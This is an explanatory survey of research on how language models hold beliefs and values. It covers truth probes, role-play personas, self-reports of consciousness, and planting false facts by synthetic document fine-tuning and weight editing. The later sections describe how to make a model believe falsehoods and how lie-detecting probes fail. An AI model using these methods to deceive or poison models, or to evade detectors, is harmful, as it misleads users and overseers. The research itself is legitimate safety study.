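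Capability seems to help models update their beliefs, as it does with decisions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. These models had received only pretraining, so post-training can't fully explain the improvement. Models may still need written reasoning to update accurately, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that they updated inaccurately without it.

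### Predictable changes of mind

A person who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident now. Statisticians call the corresponding rule the martingale condition, which requires the expected next credence to equal the present one.

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1}\mid\text{everything so far}]=p_n$$

The estimate of 50% after one head in two tosses meets this condition, because it would rise to 60% after another head and fall to 40% after a tail. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* applied this test to language models and found violations, but it used artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

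In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the context. At each step they read the probability of every option from the next-token distribution. Under the martingale condition, these probabilities, averaged over many runs, should stay level, but they shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. A level average is necessary for the condition to hold, but does not prove that it holds in each run.

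The researchers removed most of the drift by starting the series with five answers the model had given separately. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift. The researchers point out that such training can make a false answer as steady as a true one.

The researchers interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it cannot reach immediately, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On one set of commonsense questions, the model chose the correct option 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers averaged its long series of answers. Starting with the five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The model's own guesses seem to have led it away from correct answers it gave when asked directly, even though they added no evidence about the question.

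### How well one belief survives alongside the others

A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, yet also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim about Oslo would then be less secure than its probability suggests. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of this difference. For a belief $P$, they take every other statement $x$ that the model does not reject and estimate the probability of $P$ given $x$. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements that leave it above a threshold $t$:

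$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

If a belief's probability stays above the threshold $t$ given 176 of 200 statements, its stability is 0.88. The researchers estimated these probabilities by applying truth probes to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$", and set $t$ to the lowest score among the statements the probe classified as believed.

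In a test of 12 open models on city locations, medical treatments and the meanings of words, average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for treatments and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Beliefs that were unusually fragile for their probability in one model tended to be in others too, so the rest of the variation was not all noise. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

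Dies and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs of equal probability but different stability, then having a user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge, and were clearly above zero in only 11 combinations.

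The absolute scores are less reliable than the rankings. A statement about one city is usually irrelevant to where another city is, so a coherent reasoner should keep nearly all of these beliefs. Low scores may partly reflect how poorly the probe handles "given" sentences, and Dies and colleagues found that estimating the conditional probabilities another way moved the scores closer to 1. High stability isn't always desirable, since a false belief that no evidence could change would get a perfect score.

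### Fitting values to choices

To study a model's values, researchers usually start with its choices rather than with numbers it states. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing from a list of 510 that ranged from personal finances to global politics. They then looked for utilities, numbers that represent how much a model favours each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927.

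In Thurstone's model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $k$. Suppose every $\sigma$ is 1 and outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The model should then choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. The last figure follows from the other two, so researchers can test the fit on pairs that they did not use to estimate the utilities. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly whatever the numbers.

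Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities described the choices well, and that larger, more capable models had more coherent preferences. They concluded that models acquire value systems as they grow. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country depended on ruling out a neutral answer, but the basic finding that one ranking can predict forced choices has held up better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88%.

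### Small edits that break the ranking

A good fit to one list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by editing outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They made seven versions of each, changing one feature step by step so that every version was better than the last. If a model prefers a modest improvement in people's health to a tax cut, it should prefer a larger improvement to the tax cut too. Otherwise it prefers the larger improvement to the modest one, the modest one to the tax cut, and the tax cut to the larger improvement.

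The researchers kept 100 of these ladders after another model had checked the order of the steps. They compared each step with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times, and counted how often a model's preference for the edited outcome rose or stayed the same at every step. A model that chose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time would fail because its preference fell from 50% to 48%.

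Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could recognise the intended order. The contradictions appeared when the comparison included an unrelated outcome.

| Model | Sequences with no reversal, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
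| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. All three GPT-5.4 models were more coherent with reasoning, but GLM-4.5 was less coherent.

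The measure is strict. Seven different scores in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 tries, so even 25% is far from random, and most of the failing sequences still rose overall. However, a model that always chose the edited outcome, whatever its quality, would also pass, because its scores would stay flat. This probably helps Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score although its choices showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of sequences.

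### Preferences that do not motivate

Coherent preferences might have no effect outside the survey. Zhou and Ackerman told models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three LLM judges compared the resulting texts without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund. The researchers used 8,400 pairs of prompts and also tested other changes to see whether the judges could detect a difference in quality.

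| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing compared with a contest with nothing at stake. A direct appeal for effort did improve it, so the models were capable of writing better. Their work also got worse when the consequences were harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. Letting them reason before writing essays did not change the result.

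Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals. But a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for every client and still care what the clients do. Preferences may also affect only some kinds of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

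A model's account of its own conduct may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" were about as predictive as answers about the model itself. Some stated preferences may therefore describe what AI assistants are usually like.

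### Why facts may fit together better than values

The contrast comes partly from how strict the tests are. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for noise and gives credit for getting most cases in roughly the right order. The value ladders also do well on comparably lenient measures, since a smooth rising curve fits the models' choices closely and the step on the ladder helps predict new choices. Factual beliefs, too, fail strict tests. Dies and colleagues checked whether the probabilities for pairs of factual statements were exactly coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs passed for any model and subject, although most needed only small corrections.

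There are still reasons to expect a model's answers to fit together better on factual questions than on value judgments. A patient either has kidney disease or does not, and what people write about the disease reflects the same underlying facts. Training that rewards correct answers pushes all of a model's estimates towards the truth, which makes them more consistent with one another. No such fact settles how much cleaner a river must become to justify a given tax rise. The training text contains many incompatible answers to that question, and a model can learn all of them.

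Ajayi and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their models were least coherent on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree deeply, and most coherent on saving lives and species. But these results are weak evidence because they come from three ladders for freedom, one for religion and four for lives and species.

Models' answers may also be inconsistent because comparing unlike things is difficult, even when the preferences are someone else's. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $20 to them. The models' answers did not fit any single set of utilities.

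The experiments on conduct also test factual beliefs and values in different ways. In Smolin and Wilder's prompts, the user supplies the goal and often the exact rule, so the model only has to use its belief to decide which side of a threshold the case falls on. In Zhou and Ackerman's contest, the model would have to work harder because of its own preference. A model could pass the first test and fail the second because it does what the user asks and has few aims of its own.

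Political questions often involve both facts and preferences. Whether a minimum-wage rise reduced employment is a question of fact, but people's answers tend to follow their politics, as do the answers in much of the text that models learn from. A model's estimates of such effects might be as coherent as its estimates of kidney disease or as inconsistent as its choices between rivers and taxes. Researchers could test this by using the sixteen kinds of prompt, some of which involve bets, to ask the model about the results of unpublished wage studies, and checking whether one number still predicts its answers.

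## Reading belief from a model's internal activations

The tests described so far infer a model's beliefs from its answers and choices. A truth probe uses the model's activations instead, so in principle it can show that a model represents a claim as false while asserting it. The examples researchers use to build the probe largely determine whether it detects belief or something that usually accompanies belief.

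### How a truth probe works

A researcher starts with sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and similar false ones. The model reads each sentence, and the researcher records the activations at one layer of the network, usually at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives a list of numbers $h$ for each sentence, with the label "true" or "false". The probe is a formula that turns the list into a probability:

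$$p(\text{true})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k}}$$

Here $w$ has one weight per activation, and $b$ is a constant. Software sets them so that true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. Suppose there were only two activations, and the software set $w=(1.5,-0.5)$ and $b=-1$. A sentence with activations $(2,0)$ would have $w\cdot h+b=2$, which gives a probability of 88%. A sentence with activations $(0,1)$ would have $w\cdot h+b=-1.5$, which gives 18%.

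Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. A probe with one weight per activation can separate almost any 1,600 sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training sentences is no evidence that the probe detects truth. Researchers have to test it on new sentences, preferably about another subject, for example by training it on sentences about cities and testing it on sentences about chemical elements. A common measure takes pairs of one true and one false sentence and counts how often the probe gives the true one the higher score, where guessing would score 50%.

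### From early probes to better controls

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier of this general kind in their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided the need for labels by pairing each claim with its negation and looking for a direction in the activations that gave the two claims probabilities adding up to one, with one of them close to certain. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that true and false statements lie on different sides of a roughly linear boundary, which is why a simple formula can separate them.

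Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a probe might track something that merely correlates with truth. Burns's method has this weakness because popular opinion also tends to switch between yes and no when a sentence is negated, so a probe that tracks popular opinion could satisfy the same condition. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other properties that a probe can track instead of correctness, including answer length and cues in the question. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the model already represents.

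Later researchers responded by adding negated sentences and more varied subjects to the training data. Some also altered the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Kenneth Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along a truth direction, which suggests that the direction helps produce those answers.

A more demanding test uses examples in which truth is separated from the features that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes this way. They told three open models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 replies, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant. Most probes ranked the assistant's true replies above the characters' false ones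 in 86% to 94% of pairs from Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt, because every true reply followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's.

The researchers therefore placed both replies after the character's prompt. The accuracy of a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 90% to 33%, meaning that the probe usually rated the false reply as more truthful. A probe trained on true and false facts presented as chat replies fell only from 90% to 89%.

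In another test, the instruction was to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The two replies on offer were the right answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes usually scored the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed scores on some other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, because honest replies in their training data usually followed them.

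Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training data included prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. In those examples, the true reply is disobedient and unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth. The new probe ranked 98% of pairs correctly whichever prompt came first. It also got perfect scores on the special tests, but its training data was designed to help with those. There may be other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the special tests, but only 17% on replies that followed the character's prompt.

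A failed probe doesn't show that the truth is missing from a model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model always gives the prescribed answer in the probe's training examples, the probe can't distinguish truth from obedience, even though a better-trained probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

### What a model represents while it plays Darwin

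A model told to play Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether such role-play changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. They mainly studied 15 historical personas, because records show roughly what such people believed. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

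For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 false claims that people in the persona's era believed and 120 false claims on matching topics that they rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that the aether exists, and the second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since the claims in both groups are false, their present-day truth can't explain a change in the probe's score for only one group.

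The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona using a detailed system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt (in-context learning), or fine-tuning on 300 replies in character. The model identified itself as the character in every test with the system prompt and in 98% of tests after fine-tuning, but in only half of the tests with 32 biographical examples.

All three methods favoured claims that the persona would have accepted, but did not make them look true. At one layer, the system prompts lowered the probe's raw score for every kind of statement, partly because the surrounding chat format shifts all the scores. The average fell by 1.88 for falsehoods that people of the era rejected and by 0.91 for falsehoods that they believed, a difference the researchers call "protection". A separate probe for what the persona would endorse pointed in a direction almost unrelated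 to the truth probe's, so the truth probe doesn't seem to have been measuring endorsement.

The researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning raised the score for the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Their score was already about 0.38 before fine-tuning, perhaps because outdated science sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.

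The researchers compared this with two more intensive kinds of training. Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it express harmful views on other subjects. The researchers also wrote false claims as the model's own replies and challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They adapted this test from work on facts implanted by fine-tuning.

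| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" (0–1 scale) | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern what people believed in the persona's era. In the last row, the shift is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the percentages cover a wider set of 390 false claims, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

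The 14% rate also varied between personas, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Personas created by system prompts or biographical examples defended their false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned ones. For comparison, the fine-tuned personas defended their era's true beliefs 65% of the time, and falsehoods that their era rejected 0.5% of the time.

In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin responds to a challenge by saying "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrawing the claim about the aether. The model is still playing Darwin, so it hasn't reverted to the ordinary assistant. A real Victorian naturalist might have answered the same way, but the personas abandoned their era's false beliefs far more readily than its true ones, and someone living in 1882 could not have made that distinction.

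This complicates the idea that a persona has its own beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account, a believer should not only assert a claim but also rely on it and stand by it when nothing counts against it. The lightly trained Darwin persona says the aether exists, which the same model's assistant persona does not, but Darwin often neither relies on the claim nor stands by it. It is closer to an actor's character than to a second believer inside the model. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe could still pick out what the assistant would call true when the prompt described a flat-earther, which supports this reading.

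Heavier training appears to change the model itself. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and the probe's scores fell for truths that the persona's era would have rejected. This fall appeared with a probe retrained on the altered model but not with the original probe. The misaligned model defended its false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so a general tendency to resist correction does not fully explain why it defended them.

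Small shifts in the probe results for the lighter methods might partly reflect a poor probe. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain statements, much like Sturgeon's, ranked only 63% of pairs correctly on their own role-play data. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe ranked 92% of ordinary facts correctly in chat format at layer 56, but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so the choice of layer may explain some of the discrepancy.

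Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the claims appeared in the user's message instead of the model's reply, though Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the claims to the reply. The challenges provide better support because they don't depend on the probe. The fine-tuned model was more likely to defend claims that the probe scored higher. The defence rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above it.

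### Changing what counts as true

A probe needs a rule for statements that are neither true nor false. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct within a cartoon, while "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" refers to places that researchers made up. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025) tests what happens to ordinary true statements when such cases count as true. The tests used 16 open models and covered statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings.

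They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled either the well-known fiction or the made-up statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements it had accepted before but now rejected. As a control, they did the same with random numbers that resembled activations. In a separate experiment without the probe, they put 100 of the fictional or made-up statements in the prompt before asking the model whether a real statement was correct.

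| Change | Cities | Treatments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe retrained, made-up statements count as true | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe retrained, known fiction counts as true | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Probe retrained, random numbers count as true | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Made-up statements in the prompt | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Known fiction in the prompt | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

The percentages are out of all the true statements tested, including those the probe or model had initially rejected. When the made-up statements counted as true, the probe stopped accepting 47% of the true word definitions it had initially accepted.

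The 32.7% reflects a change in the probe, not in any model's beliefs, because the models' weights and activations were the same before and after the probe was retrained. Made-up definitions such as "Dostab is a scencer" lie so close to real ones in the activations that reclassifying them moves the probe's boundary through the real ones. Known fiction lies further away, perhaps because it appeared in the training data and models represent it as fiction. The result for cities suggests that the problem is much smaller where models have plenty of knowledge.

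The prompts changed the models' answers, and the made-up statements again disrupted them more than the fiction did on every subject. But the researchers didn't include a prompt with 100 ordinary true statements, so some of the effect might come from putting any long list before the question. The gap between fiction and made-up statements is better evidence, and it is only about three percentage points for treatments and words.

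Researchers who probe moral or political claims face a similar problem. They have to decide whether to label a claim such as "the voting age should fall" true, false or neither, and that choice could affect how the probe classifies other claims.

### Claims about the model itself

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked whether models represent their usual denials of consciousness as true. They put 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", to open models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. They also asked a negated version of each question, and versions about humans and about language models in general.

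They trained their probe on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To stop it from just predicting the model's next word, they included prompts that told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No". They also asked whether the model knew how to make drugs or weapons, assuming that it did but that post-training had taught it to deny this. The probe could detect some false denials on new subjects. For example, when Qwen3 32B denied knowing about fraud or hacking, the probe gave "Yes" a probability close to one.

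The models said that humans are conscious and usually denied that they themselves were, and the probe's readings mostly matched these answers. When the prompt forced Qwen3 32B to answer "Yes", its output changed completely, but the probe's probability that it was conscious stayed below 25%. Two other kinds of probe were less reliable, and under the same prompt the reading from one of them rose from about 15% to 79%, matching the model's forced answer.

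Kaiser and Enderby also tried a "self-referential" prompt, which tells a model to keep its attention on its own act of focusing. The table gives the average probabilities for the general questions.

| Model and prompt | Model says it is conscious | Probe: "conscious" | Probe: "not conscious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, ordinary | 5% | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B, self-referential | 31% | 5% | 3% |
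| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 22% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-referential | 45% | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, ordinary | 9% | 15% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, self-referential | 16% | 27% | 37% |

The two probe columns should add up to about 100% if a belief is coherent. They come reasonably close with ordinary prompts, but Qwen's total is only 8% with the self-referential prompt. Because the probe rates both the claim and its negation as false, it gives almost no information about what the model believes under that prompt. The models' "Yes" answers also rose mainly on a few questions, such as whether they can attend to their own mental states.

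Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) introduced the self-referential prompt in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* and found stronger effects. They tested seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models 50 times each. After the prompt, the models reported some kind of experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In the control conditions, which included writing about Roman history and discussing consciousness as a concept, six of the seven almost never did. Claude 4 Opus, the exception, reported experience in every trial where it received only the final question.

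Berg and colleagues then altered the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, which researchers label according to the text that activates them. They turned two to four features linked to deception and role-play down or up together while asking the model whether it was conscious. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they turned the features down, and in 16% when they turned them up.

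The model may have been role-playing when it denied being conscious. Berg and colleagues support this with a test of common misconceptions, on which the model was truthful 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. Turning the features up could also have caused that gap by making the answers worse. Turning the features down didn't make the model claim to be conscious in the control conditions, or make it more willing to write violent or toxic text. These results suggest that it didn't weaken the effects of post-training in general, though Berg and colleagues don't rule out a partial weakening.

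The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Kaiser and Enderby read the activations of unaltered models, while Berg and colleagues changed the activations and observed the answers. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that turning down the features may create a new state in which the model represents itself as conscious, rather than expose an existing belief. Kim and colleagues' results make this plausible, since altering activations in their models raised ratings of mind for animals and machines as well as for the model itself. The first two studies also used different versions of Llama, and the probe worked poorly under the prompt on which Berg and colleagues' effect depends.

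Researchers could test the suggestion by applying a probe to the same model before and after turning the features down. If the model had been hiding a belief, the probe should mark its denial as false even before the change. If the intervention creates the belief, the probe's reading should change along with the answer. The probe would first have to give consistent readings for claims and their negations under the self-referential prompt.

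Even a perfect probe would show only what the model represents about itself, and that could be mistaken. Whether or not it is conscious, a model might sincerely represent itself as lacking experience because its training text described it that way, or as conscious because it learned from people who describe their own experiences. Berg and colleagues do not claim that the model is conscious, and Tangermann's *If You Turn Down an AI’s Ability to Lie* quotes Chalmers on a more basic difficulty: "We don't have a theory of consciousness."

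## Implanting a single false fact by fine-tuning

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. Fine-tuning could make a language model answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature, but that would change only one answer. A person who believed cakes should bake at 450°F would also write different recipes, choose a different default setting for an oven's software, and expect a bakery's ovens to wear out sooner. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing a claim includes relying on it in cases like these. Researchers who implant a false fact therefore have to check the model's answers to questions that never mention it.

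Some facts have far more consequences. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of distance. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$, gravity has to supply the acceleration $v^2/r$ that keeps the planet on its circle, and this fixes the length $T$ of its year. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the year would grow faster with distance:

$$\frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{GM}{r^2}\;\Rightarrow\;T=\frac{2\pi r^{3/2}}{\sqrt{GM}},\qquad \frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{GM}{r^3}\;\Rightarrow\;T=\frac{2\pi r^{2}}{\sqrt{GM}}$$

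Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 12 Earth years under the real inverse-square law of gravity and 27 under the false inverse-cube law. The false law would also make circular orbits unstable, since a slight push would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. A model that accepted the false law would have to revise much of its astronomy or explain away the observations.

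### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted these two claims and 22 others in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They adapted it from a pipeline that Rowan Wang and colleagues published in April 2025. Researchers also use SDF to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for others to study. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used similar documents to shape a model's values.

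The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description gives evidence for the claim and can answer questions it raises, such as whether the new law of gravity changes the length of the Earth's year. In the description for the false claim about cakes, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model then lists types of document that might exist in this world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and then criticises and revises each one.

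For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, for about $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama on the mixture using LoRA and the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a short marker, which the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact where it was irrelevant, for example by mentioning a particular drug in general advice about careers in healthcare policy.

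The researchers compared SDF with two cheaper methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The other method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats a matrix $W$ in one layer as a lookup table that turns an activation $k$, standing for the subject of a sentence, into an output that helps produce the rest. To replace 350°F with 450°F, it looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix such that

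$$(W+\Delta)k=v^*,\qquad \Delta k_0=0$$

where $v^*$ is an output that leads to "450°F". The second condition protects other knowledge. The activations $k_0$ come from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia, and the edit should leave the layer's response to them unchanged.

Direct editing suits facts with a short subject and a short answer, such as the capital of France. To implant a whole imagined world, the researchers had to break it into single sentences and make a separate edit to the model for each one. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. An edit containing only "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" gives the model no way to connect the result to Kansas. If the sentence includes all the context, the activation for its subject also carries information about the other words, and the edit attaches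 the new answer to the wrong thing. Adding rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

### Tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, their term for how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. A deep belief affects the model's answers on related subjects, survives doubt and argument, and resembles ordinary knowledge in the model's activations. Nine of their 24 claims are "egregious" ones that contradict basic knowledge, such as the cake and gravity claims. Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as that children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four. Five concern events shortly before the end of the model's training data, like the Kansas vote, and five concern events after it.

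| Test | Procedure | SDF | Prompting | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Write software for a smart oven | Uses the claim, unless egregious | Uses the claim, unless egregious | Mostly fails |
| Causal implications | Describe heat safety rules for a commercial bakery | Uses the claim | Uses the claim | Mostly fails |
| Fermi estimates | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Uses the claim | Uses the claim | Mostly fails |
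| Warning | Answer after reading that recent training was false | Slight drop | Large drop | Fails |
| Self-critique | Find the error in a text that asserts the claim | Misses it, unless the claim is very implausible | Large drop | Fails |
| Debate | Four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet | Keeps most claims | Often gives way | Fails |
| Ordinary truth probe | Classify the claim from activations | Looks true, unless very egregious | Looks true, unless very egregious | Mostly looks false |
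| Adversarial truth probe | Same, after training on implanted facts | Looks false, except for most recent events | Looks false | Looks false |

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes in baking at 450°F should allow more for replacing them, even though the question doesn't mention temperature. Implanting a false law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the documents were in English.

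An LLM judge decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers dropped the answers that fitted neither. If 60 answers in 100 followed the false claim, 20 followed the true one and 20 were unclear, the score would be 60 out of 80, or 75%. A model that often avoids the subject could get a high score from the few answers in which it takes a side. This matters most for events after the end of the training data, where the original model declined half of the direct questions and the fine-tuned model declined a fifth.

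Prompting looks as good as SDF on the tests of use, because the model can reread the claim each time it answers, but the two methods differ when the model is challenged. In the debate about Kansas, the SDF model defended the 52% to 48% result throughout, citing high turnout in rural counties, while the prompted model eventually admitted that it had tried to "force a narrative". When the models were told that some of their recent training was false, the prompted model gave the real result at once, and the SDF model repeated the false one.

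The inverse-cube law of gravity shows why no single test of belief is enough. The fine-tuned model used the law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Models also tended to reject egregious implanted claims when they had to choose between full descriptions of the true and implanted versions of the world. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the main difficulty is measuring the right ones. The gravity model fits this description because an observer could predict its answers only by knowing which kind of question it faced. An interpretationist would therefore have trouble saying which law it believes.

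### Belief or pretence

A model might also learn to play along with a falsehood, as the personas in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments did. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it problems in which the false answer would hurt someone. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the end of the training data. The SDF model kept to the claim even when doing so would cause harm, so it probably wasn't pretending in the same way.

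Training a model to pretend that a claim is true has a different effect. The researchers trained a model on conversations that asserted a false claim. In each one, they told the model that the claim was false and that it should act as if the claim were true. When they removed this instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. This fits the persona account, because the training seems to have changed what the model says while pretending without changing its answers as the ordinary assistant.

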